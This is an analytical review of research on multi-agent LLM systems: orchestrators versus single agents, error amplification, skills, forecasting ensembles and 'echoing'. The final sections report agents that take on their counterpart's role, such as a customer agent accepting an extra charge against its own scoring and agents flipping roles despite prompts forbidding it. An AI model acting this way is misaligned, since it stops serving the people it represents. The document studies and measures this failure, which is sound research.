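The day before Anthropic published its account, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argued against this kind of architecture. Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, a competitor that makes the coding agent Devin. He thinks isolated subagents make conflicting decisions. In his example, a user asks for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two mismatched parts.

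Copying the user's request into each brief would help, but Yan doesn't think this is enough. In a real product, the request often comes after a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have opened several files before it divided the work. Any detail from that conversation or those files could affect what a subtask means. Yan therefore recommends that agents share full traces instead of single messages.

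Even then, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may have completely different styles. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. By default, he would rule out any architecture that ignores this. He prefers a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to condense the history if it gets too long for the context window. He defended the same view a few months later in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). He supports it with examples and Cognition's experience, but gives no measurements.

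A complete brief answers part of this objection. If the first subagent's brief had included the name Flappy Bird and a description of how the game looks, the subagent would probably not have copied Super Mario. The clash of styles is harder to prevent, because the orchestrator would have to foresee each choice and specify it in both briefs. It might specify the colours and the size of the bird, but even a small program involves many more choices.

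This problem affects research less. Reports on 2021 and 2025 don't have to fit together as closely as two pieces of code, and if the reports contradict each other, the lead agent can send another subagent to check. Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for work in which the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said that most coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. The two companies therefore disagreed less than the title of Yan's article suggests.

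### Agents that write and agents that advise

The most direct challenge to Yan's position is CAID, a multi-agent coding system described in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026). A manager agent works out which parts of a program depend on which others, then gives each engineer agent a separate copy of the files and a brief in JSON, a structured text format. The engineers write code and run tests. When one finishes, the manager merges its work into the main version, resolves any conflicts and updates the plan before assigning the next part.

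CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points on Commit0, where agents write Python libraries from scratch. Geng reports a 26.7% improvement on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The gains held for three models. Letting the single agent run for longer did not close the gap, because it went in circles or broke code that had worked. The longer runs control for computation better than Anthropic's comparison does, although the single agent might have used the same computation better by making several fresh attempts.

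Results were significantly worse when the engineers edited the same copy of the files instead of separate copies. Geng doesn't report a version with vaguer briefs, so it's unclear how much the JSON instructions contributed.

To limit conflicting decisions, the manager holds back parts that depend on unfinished work. Merging and testing then reveal many of the remaining conflicts. A test will fail if one engineer renames a function and another still calls it by its old name, but it would probably not detect that a bird and a background have different styles.

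Yan (2026) notes in *Multi-Agents* that the impressive demonstrations with many agents, such as building a C compiler, have a simple criterion of success that software can check, which most real projects lack. He still recommends against letting many agents write in parallel, but he now reports good results when one agent writes and others advise it.

One such adviser is a reviewer that reads Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that this works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coding agent's context, which goes against his earlier advice to share everything. A fresh reviewer has less text to distract it, and because it has to work out the purpose from the code, it may question something that the user wrongly asked for. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context, so the size of the advantage is unclear.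 The coding agent has to compare the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions, or it may start fixing things that nobody asked it to change.

Cognition also lets an agent consult a stronger model when it gets stuck. Here, sharing the full context worked better, and a broad question such as "what should I do?" was more useful than a narrow one. When the agent had not read an important file, the stronger model often made up theories about it. Yan's solution is to instruct the stronger model to tell the agent to read the file and ask again, which gives the stronger model an alternative to guessing.

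Devin can now manage other Devins, and Yan's experience with this adds to Anthropic's four parts of a brief. The managing Devins tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when they did not know the code well. They also wrote as if the other agents had information they had never received. A complete brief specifies the result and the limits, but it doesn't have to specify every step. For example, a manager that hasn't read the payment code should probably write "make sure a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice" and leave the choice of file and function to the agent that will read it.

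### Skills in place of subagents

Before these exchanges, the developers of OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, had made a case for single agents. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* dates from when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were recent models. It describes a coding system with five roles, in which the verifier has no tools for finding files and so can't look at another file if it needs to check a repair. He adds that summaries passed between agents lose details and that someone must maintain a prompt for every additional agent. Like Yan, Neubig offers arguments but no measurements. He also co-authored the research behind CAID, so he doesn't reject teams in general.

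A single agent may need the instructions of all five roles. Neubig suggests either putting them all in one long prompt, which costs more and can distract the model, or retrieving the relevant ones for each task. By October 2026, Anthropic was recommending the second approach for many business systems. Its *Building agents* (2026) advises moving many subagents back into the main agent and turning their instructions into skills.

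A skill is a folder with a file of instructions. According to Anthropic, the agent starts with only the name and description of each skill in its context and loads the rest when a task calls for it. An agent can also search for tools as it needs them, which Anthropic says can cut token use by up to 85% and help the agent choose the right tool. In an invented version for the online shop, the instructions of `policy-checker` would become a skill, and the agent that talks to the owner would load it and open the courier contract itself.

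This change helps show what specifications do, because it keeps the written instructions but removes the separate agent. Anthropic reports that across several business customers, a single agent with skills often produced better results than either subagents or one huge prompt, usually at lower cost and with less delay. If that is right, the written instructions were useful even though dividing the work among agents often wasn't. Anthropic doesn't name the customers or publish the quality scores, but its *Building agents* reports that one customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

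Anthropic traces many of the problems to the way large companies build agents. Each department makes its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart. Details get lost between agents, departments add conflicting rules to the shared prompt, and each department tests only its own part. A single agent doesn't lose details this way because it has seen the results of its earlier steps. Using one wouldn't necessarily remove the conflicting rules, since departments can write conflicting skills too.

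A single agent can also keep its context fairly clean by filtering tool results before reading them. It may then get part of the benefit that builders expect from context isolation. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp without this filtering and 61.6% with it.

Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up, when tasks can run in parallel in contexts that nobody needs afterwards, and when an agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. Verification and separate permissions are also good reasons to use them. Neubig would use several agents when one has access to confidential information or when they act for different people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes the narrower view that the main value of subagents is to save space in the main agent's context, and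 he warns against splitting work among dozens of specialists.

An orchestrator can now also save money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic suggests having its expensive Fable 5 model plan the work and the cheaper Sonnet 5 do the searching. On BrowseComp, this achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost. This setup gives up a little performance to save money, whereas in 2025 Anthropic presented the orchestrator as a way to get better answers for more money. The two results come from different tests, so they can't show how much the advantage of a team of agents has shrunk.

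*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises companies that want to merge their subagents to measure first. A company starts with about ten sample tasks that have known good results, then moves one subagent at a time into the main agent, beginning with those that depend most on each other. It runs each task several times, because in one example a new error appeared in only one of two runs. Cornelißen notes that the article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools, and that a separate test by Vals AI in October 2026 found hardly any improvement from teams of agents, at a much higher cost.

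In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-support system became faster after merging its subagents, but the main agent answered a question about a delivery date without checking with the shipping specialist, which had been responsible for looking up the date in the old system. A skill could restore the check with an explicit rule, such as "give a delivery date only after you have looked up the order", but the agent would still have to load the skill and follow it. It would be more reliable for the software to block any answer with a delivery date unless the trace contains the lookup.

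## Whether a central orchestrator stops errors: the comparison of 180 configurations

An orchestrator reads every subagent's report before the user does, so it could catch errors even if the specifications were badly written. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. But in the same study, teams with an orchestrator solved 46.3% of tasks and single agents solved 46.6%, so the lower amplification does not mean that an orchestrator prevents three quarters of wrong answers.

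### Five arrangements of the same models

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | A single loop with all the tools | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | Three agents work separately, and the software joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
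| Central orchestrator | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Peer debate | Three agents exchange answers over three rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that also exchange some messages | 44.3 | 45.2% |

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the study, describes 180 configurations, which combine nine models, five arrangements and four benchmarks. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later version of the paper adds two benchmarks of programming and command-line work, for a total of 260 configurations. The averages above cover all six benchmarks.

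Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. Agents with different jobs had different role texts, but Kim and colleagues did not test other versions of those texts. The study therefore can't show what effect better specifications would have had.

Kim and colleagues also tried to equalise computation. They report a matched average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, and say they gave the single agent more rounds to make up for working alone. But the match seems to have been loose. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three subagents taking three steps each per round could take 45 over five rounds. Orchestrated teams had 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens and single agents had 67.7, at nearly the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the orchestrated teams did no better on average even with more computation.

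### What "17.2 times" means

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The first compares how often a team and a single agent fail. If P is the share of tasks solved, the error rate is E = 1 − P, and the amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. With the success rates above, this gives:

```text
One agent:             E = 1 − 0.466 = 0.534
Independent agents:    E = 1 − 0.370 = 0.630    0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18
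Central orchestrator:  E = 1 − 0.463 = 0.537    0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01
```

In 1,000 tasks, the single agent would fail 534, the independent agents 630 and the orchestrated team 537. A factor of 17.2 would be impossible on this measure, because a team that failed all 1,000 tasks would fail only 1.87 times as often as the single agent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. It assumes that each of n agents handles one part of a task, that their errors are independent and equally likely, and that any surviving error ruins the result. Under these assumptions, the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent. If three agents each err 10% of the time, at least one errs in 27.1% of tasks, an amplification of 2.7 against a limit of 3. If an orchestrator catches and repairs half of the errors, the failure rate falls to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.4.

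The headline figures come from the second definition, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification. They describe it as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, and estimate it from the tokens in the traces. The factor is 7.8 for debating teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues give no formula, so readers can't recompute these numbers. The description also seems to conflict with their results for independent agents. These agents never coordinate, so Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among them, yet they have by far the highest factor.

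Trace-level amplification had no detectable overall effect on performance (p = 0.66) in a regression that included the study's other measures of coordination. This is weak evidence that amplification doesn't matter, because Kim and colleagues used a single value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks, and five values are too few to separate several overlapping measures. The ranking is plausible, since a team that compares its answers should let fewer errors through. But the two headline figures don't measure how many wrong or invented facts reach a user.

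### The errors that became rarer

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors, a measure closer to hallucination, using validators designed for each benchmark. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work had 22.7% fewer of these errors than single agents. The reduction was 31.4% on financial tasks, where numbers are easier to check. Independent agents had 4.6% more errors than single agents.

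The study also breaks errors down by type:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Calculation error of more than 5% | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Omitting something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | Not applicable | 0% | 1.8% |

Omissions fell the most, by 66.8% according to Kim and colleagues. That figure is correct only for a starting point near the top of the baseline range. From the bottom of the range, the reduction would be about 47%.

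None of these categories matches hallucination in the sense used here. An invented revenue figure could count as a factual error, but so could a real figure with a rounding mistake. Kim and colleagues call the second category "numerical drift", by which they mean accumulated calculation errors, not an agent straying from its task. Their results are fair evidence that checking removes some factual errors, but they don't show how many of those errors were invented facts.

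### Where teams helped and where they did harm

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's relative change from it.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9% |
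| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified. The hybrid scored 39% lower on PlanCraft and 2% lower on SWE-bench Verified. The PlanCraft losses are too large to dismiss, but the SWE-bench Verified losses are less certain because each combination of model and arrangement had only 20 tasks, which leaves a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

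Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task can be divided into parts. In the financial tasks, one subagent can study regulation and news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent worked through these sources one after another and explored them less broadly.

A PlanCraft task is a short chain of steps that depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator split this work among three subagents. One researched the recipe, one checked the inventory and one crafted the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary. Messages between the agents used tokens they needed for the task itself.

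Their other explanation is that a good single agent leaves little room for improvement. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks, using a team tended to make no difference or worsen results. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, although the table contains exceptions. Debate improved results on Workbench, where the single agent was well above 45%, and an orchestrator worsened them on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was well below.

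Chance may exaggerate the pattern on the two small benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved one of the 20 tasks alone and seven with an orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 alone and 11 with an orchestrator. When luck lowers or raises a model's solo score, its score in the next arrangement will usually move back in the other direction.

Kim and Liu write that the study's predictive model finds the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. In the paper's later version, the 87% refers to held-out configurations from benchmarks already used to fit the model. Kim and colleagues also tested the predictive model on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It recommended the hybrid for all three, but the hybrid was never the best. An orchestrator did help these newer models with web research, raising their success rates from 45% to 48%, 36% to 44% and 34% to 48%.

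### When the orchestrator catches an error, and when it makes one

Kim and colleagues describe the check in general terms. The orchestrator compares the reasoning in its subagents' outputs before combining them, and has several rounds to resolve inconsistencies.

Suppose two subagents studying a company merger report different revenues for the target, $4.2 billion and $2.4 billion. The orchestrator can detect that at least one figure is wrong, and the useful response is to send a subagent back to the company's filing. It could also choose the figure that looks more plausible, which takes less work but may discard the correct one. If both subagents had copied $4.2 billion from the same mistaken article, the orchestrator would have no contradiction to detect.

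Nobody checks the orchestrator in this arrangement, so its mistakes can go uncorrected. In PlanCraft, the mistake was the division of the work, and even a subagent that checked the inventory perfectly could not correct the decision to give it that job.

A review can also make correct work wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a threshold for agents that discuss their answers, and the same arithmetic applies to an orchestrator's review. If the review has a chance a of correcting a wrong answer and a chance b of making a correct one wrong, it lowers accuracy whenever the share of answers that were already correct is above a / (a + b).

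For example, suppose an orchestrator corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of correct ones, so the threshold is 60%. If the subagents get 40 answers in 100 right, the orchestrator corrects 18 and spoils eight, which leaves 50 right. If they get 80 right, it corrects six and spoils 16, which leaves 70 right. This could be one reason teams stop helping when single agents are already good, although Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often orchestrators spoiled correct answers.

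Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. The results show no sign that a strong orchestrator makes up for weak subagents, which it should do if its checking were a team's main strength. GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano subagents answered 19% of questions correctly, 15 points below an all-GPT-5 team. With the roles reversed, the team scored 21%. Claude and Gemini teams also did slightly better with the stronger model as subagents (42% against 37%, and 23% against 18%). These differences are small for 100 questions.

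### Coordination with the same information

Three agents that search separately may do better than one simply because they find more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the probability of 100 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world outcomes. All the events resolved after the model's training data ended. Every agent could look up the market's details and price history, but none could search the web. The prompts differed only in their role instructions.

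They compared five arrangements:

- In the independent ensemble, three agents answer separately and the software averages their probabilities.
- In the debate, three agents read one another's answers and revise their own.
- In the orchestrator arrangement, a planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their findings.
- In the pipeline, a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in sequence.
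- In the consensus arrangement, agents revise their answers until they nearly agree or have completed three rounds.

The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The score has three components:

```text
Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination
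```

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 here. Calibration error is high if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Adding the pipeline's calibration error of 0.013 to the uncertainty and subtracting its discrimination of 0.109 gives a score of 0.153.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down a prediction for each arrangement before the experiment:

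| Arrangement | Prediction | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | Both components depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | Moderate calibration error, high discrimination | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | Low calibration error, moderate discrimination | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | $0.31 |
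| Debate | Both components fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Both components very low | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | $0.10 |

They count the predictions for the ensemble, debate and consensus arrangements as at least partly upheld. This is generous, because only the ensemble prediction clearly held. Consensus had the lowest discrimination, as they predicted, but also the highest calibration error. They had predicted low error only "relative to the convergence point", which allows for this result and is hard to prove wrong. The debate prediction was about changes from round to round, which can't be tested with final scores. The pipeline prediction would fit almost any result, because a good or bad score can be attributed to the quality of the first stage.

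Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected the orchestrator's final step to improve calibration, but the orchestrator's calibration error was nearly the highest. They suggest that its uncertainty about the specialists' findings made its probabilities less accurate. On the questions that every arrangement completed, dividing the work among specialists and combining their findings did no better than the ensemble, which averaged three separate answers. Their Brier scores differed by only 0.0002, but the orchestrator cost three times as much.

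No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant, and none of the five beat the market's own price, which scored 0.152. The experiment also had no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether any of the teams was worth having. Nor did it equalise computation, which ranged from about 15,000 to 55,000 tokens per question. (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also mention a limit of 12,000 tokens that no arrangement reached, which can't be right.)

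One question shows how a sequence of roles can produce confidence without evidence. The question was whether the Buffalo Bills would win an American football game by enough points to cover a betting spread. Four arrangements had no useful information and gave a probability of 50%. The pipeline gave 25%, and the Bills covered the spread. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think the forecaster treated the earlier stages' analysis as evidence although it contained none. This is a single case, chosen because the arrangements disagreed so much, but it resembles the cascading hallucinations that MetaGPT's developers wanted written procedures to prevent.

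### One agent with the same computation

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A single agent could match or beat the teams.

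Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. A message based on a document can't contain more information about the answer than the document does, so a subagent's summary can lose information but not add any. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team spends more computation. This fits Anthropic's advice to use subagents once a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up.

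Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE*, the broadest recent comparison, covers nine studies, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, and examines the baseline used for each team of agents. A common baseline is a single answer from one agent. A stronger one, repeated sampling, takes several independent answers from the same model and chooses the most frequent. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer, it had no advantage over repeated sampling. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than sampled or budget-matched baselines.

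In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. A vote on the initial answers of five agents was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, accuracy was 71.5%, so the discussion removed some of the gain from asking five times.

Matching the number of agents isn't enough for a fair comparison, because agents in a debate also read one another's answers. *PACE* gives the number of single-agent samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

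```text
samples = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r
```

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds including the first answers, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as nine samples, or three per agent.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 1.5 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens. In a second test, each agent received different evidence, so communication could in principle help. The debating agents still did worse than random guessing among the four options.

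These results weaken the case for discussion between agents more than the case for orchestrated subagents with tools, because a vote can settle a multiple-choice question but can't merge three parts of a program. In the CAID coding system, the team of agents still outperformed a single agent, even though the single agent was allowed to run for longer.

### How much of the benefit comes from checking

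The wording of the specifications could account for much of the benefit or none of it. These experiments do not show which, because none varied the role texts while keeping the arrangement the same. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote only one version of each role prompt and list this as a weakness.

Kim and colleagues' data give a rough upper limit on how much checking helped. Independent agents solved 37.0% of tasks and orchestrated teams solved 46.3%, a difference of 9.3 points. Checking alone probably contributed less, because the orchestrated teams also had planning, further rounds and more than twice as many turns. The gain only brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, so on average the orchestrator mostly repaired damage caused by using several uncoordinated agents.

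The financial tasks are the best case for an orchestrator, which raised success by about 28 points over a single agent. But independent agents gained roughly 20 points without anyone comparing their answers. Checking, planning and extra rounds together account for the other eight. Most of the gain seems to come from covering more sources in parallel and from the computation this takes.

Agents can also check each other without an orchestrator. Peer debate, which works this way, solved slightly more tasks on average (47.7%). In either setup, comparing reports can reveal that two agents disagree, but only opening the source, such as the courier contract in the delivery example, can show whether either is right.

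## Echoing: agents that take on their partner's role in conversation

Agents that talk to each other directly can lose track of which role they are playing. In a test at the software company Salesforce, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had to book a room with a hotel agent running on GPT-4o. The hotel agent offered late checkout for an extra $20, which brought the price to $160, and asked whether to go ahead. The customer agent answered, "I've saved that offer for you", and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel agent then confirmed the booking.

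The customer agent had started to talk like hotel staff, and the hotel agent treated that as acceptance, although the customer agent had never said yes. The deal was probably also bad for the customer. Under its published instructions, the customer agent loses a point for every extra dollar and gains three points for late checkout, so by that scoring it lost 20 points and gained three.

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's language, perspective or goals. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) had already described something similar. It paired two GPT-3.5 agents, a "user" that gave instructions and an "assistant" that carried them out. Sometimes the assistant suddenly began giving the instructions and the user followed them, which the paper calls role flipping. The prompts included the words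 "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!", but this was apparently not enough, because the software also ended any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction.

CAMEL's agents had to begin their messages with "Instruction:" or "Solution:", so *Under the Surface* (2024) could later detect flips by checking which agent used which word. That check is easy to run, but it would miss an assistant that wrote "Solution:" and then told the user what to do. Shekkizhar and colleagues needed a method that could also judge ordinary conversation.

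### Private goals and shared messages

Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 customer agents with three seller agents, in 66 configurations. The customers ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some at several levels of reasoning effort. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pairs negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. In a fourth domain, a doctor agent and a patient agent held a consultation. The study covered more than 2,500 conversations across the four domains.

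Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring rules. The hotel agent, for example, could look up rooms and prices and make the booking, while the customer agent could save an offer and compare it with its requirements. The agents shared only their messages, so neither could see the other's budget, tool results or reasoning.

To detect echoing, the researchers gave GPT-4o each complete conversation and a description of both roles. GPT-4o reported whether either agent had spoken or acted as its partner should, which agent did so, and in which message this first happened. Its instructions for hotel conversations listed warning signs, such as a customer agent confirming a booking or welcoming guests.

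Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of a sample with about as many positive as negative cases. (The paper gives the sample size as 150, but 91.1% of 150 isn't a whole number, and all the published figures fit 82 agreements out of 90.) The reviewers rejected about 13% of the cases GPT-4o had flagged. They worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the definition well but doesn't test the definition itself.

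The choice of judge matters more. On another sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The study's rates are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often echoing occurs.

### How often agents echoed, and when

Shekkizhar and colleagues summarise the rates as 5% to 70%, depending on the model and domain. The table shows some of the customer models in the three commercial domains.

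| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the domain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the domain |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain |

The ranking has little to do with size or general ability, since the small Llama model did far better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations, so testing it only on the last of these would have understated the problem. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones could behave differently.

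Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly. Models echoed in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and 32.8% with it. The rate differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between low, medium and high reasoning effort.

Most models kept to their roles in the medical consultations. The exceptions, with their echoing rates, were GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15% to 18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%). In one case, the patient agent interpreted its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's recognised authority keeps the agents in their roles. That doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B echoed more with a doctor than with a salesperson.

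Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Conversations that contained it lasted 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the others. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that agents stick to their roles less as a conversation gets longer, which would make echoing a form of drift. But turn 7 or 8 of a nine-turn conversation is also when the two sides close the deal and hotel staff say things like "your booking is confirmed". Longer conversations also give an agent more chances to lapse. An experimenter could separate length from stage by adding several turns of small talk before the negotiation. If length is the cause, echoing should then begin earlier in the negotiation.

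Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of runs that ended with a completed task. Task completion, the usual measure of success, would therefore not have revealed any of the cases they found. Because they left out the incomplete runs, they also can't say whether echoing makes a deal less likely.

Echoing also doesn't always harm the agent that does it. In another hotel conversation, the customer agent had already booked a room for $140 when it said, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" This was absurd but did no harm. In a car sale, the dealer agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent answered as if it were the dealer, offering to "include the backup camera for you" at a total of $35,000. The dealer agent accepted, so the customer agent saved $1,000 by echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value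 of the outcomes varied substantially within a single set-up, but these examples show why that variation can't simply be attributed to echoing. A better test of harm would compare the scores of echoing and non-echoing agents in the same negotiation.

### Three versions of the customer's role

If agents echo because nobody has told them clearly enough who they are, a fuller specification should stop it. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this with three versions of each role, which build on one another. For the hotel customer, they included these words:

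| Version | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Minimal | "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room." |
| Behavioural | "Act as someone who needs accommodation and is evaluating options" |
| Identity boundary | "you are not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals" |

The task, tools, scoring rules and model stayed the same, so this is a fairly direct test of a specification's wording. The improvements were modest overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations under all three versions, and results for the OpenAI models were mixed. Small differences between versions may be chance, because 2,500 conversations divided among 22 customer agents and three versions leave only about 40 for each combination.

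Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the failure has a deeper cause than the prompt, but their published prompts leave some room for doubt. They describe the third version as an instruction not to adopt the partner's role or language, but it only specifies whose interests the agent represents. It does not include a direct instruction such as "do not speak as the hotel". Yang and colleagues, by contrast, reduced overstepping in ChatDev with prompts that contained a direct reminder and examples.

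The rest of the customer's prompt may have made echoing worse. It tells the customer agent, "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which would make more sense as an instruction to the hotel. The term "customer agent" is also close to "customer service agent", a job that language models often do. And the identity boundary version says the agent is booking "for yourself", while the instructions below it say it is booking on behalf of a human.

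These lines can't fully explain the echoing, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had the same text and mostly kept to their roles. But the experiment compares three introductions to the same confusing instructions, so clearer instructions throughout might have helped more. It does show that a builder can't count on one or two added sentences about identity to keep a susceptible model in its role.

### A role field in every message

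Changing the message format worked better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required an agent to fill in two fields each time it replied: `role`, a short description of who it was, and `message`, the text for its partner. The software passed on only the `message` field. With this format, echoing fell to about 9%.

The 9% figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models, in 24 configurations. The researchers did not test the format on the Gemini models, which couldn't reliably combine tools with structured output at the time. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that echoed most, therefore explains part of the gap between 9% and the study's overall averages. Shekkizhar and colleagues still describe the reduction as drastic.

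The `role` field probably helps because the agent writes it just before its message. A model generates each token based on the text before it, so an agent that has just written "customer who wants a room" is less likely to welcome guests to the hotel. The original specification contains the same information, but by turn eight it is several pages of negotiation back. Another possibility is that any rigid format makes a model less chatty, and so less like a receptionist. Replacing `role` with a neutral field, such as the date, would show which explanation is right.

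An agent can name its own role and still take on its partner's. In one supply negotiation, OpenAI's o3 wrote "As a customer agent" in its private reasoning but still sent the seller a formal sales proposal for 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each. The phrase appeared among other thoughts about quotes and quality scores, whereas the `role` field comes directly before the message.

The researchers' other remedy, a reminder every few turns, made matters worse. Their software added a heading about reasserting the agent's identity, followed by the role text, to the agent's own most recent message in the conversation history. Because its past messages now sometimes ended with this note, the agent began to write the note itself. One customer agent told the hotel "You're all set for your stay", asked whether it could help with anything else, and then printed the heading and the line "You are a customer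 agent."

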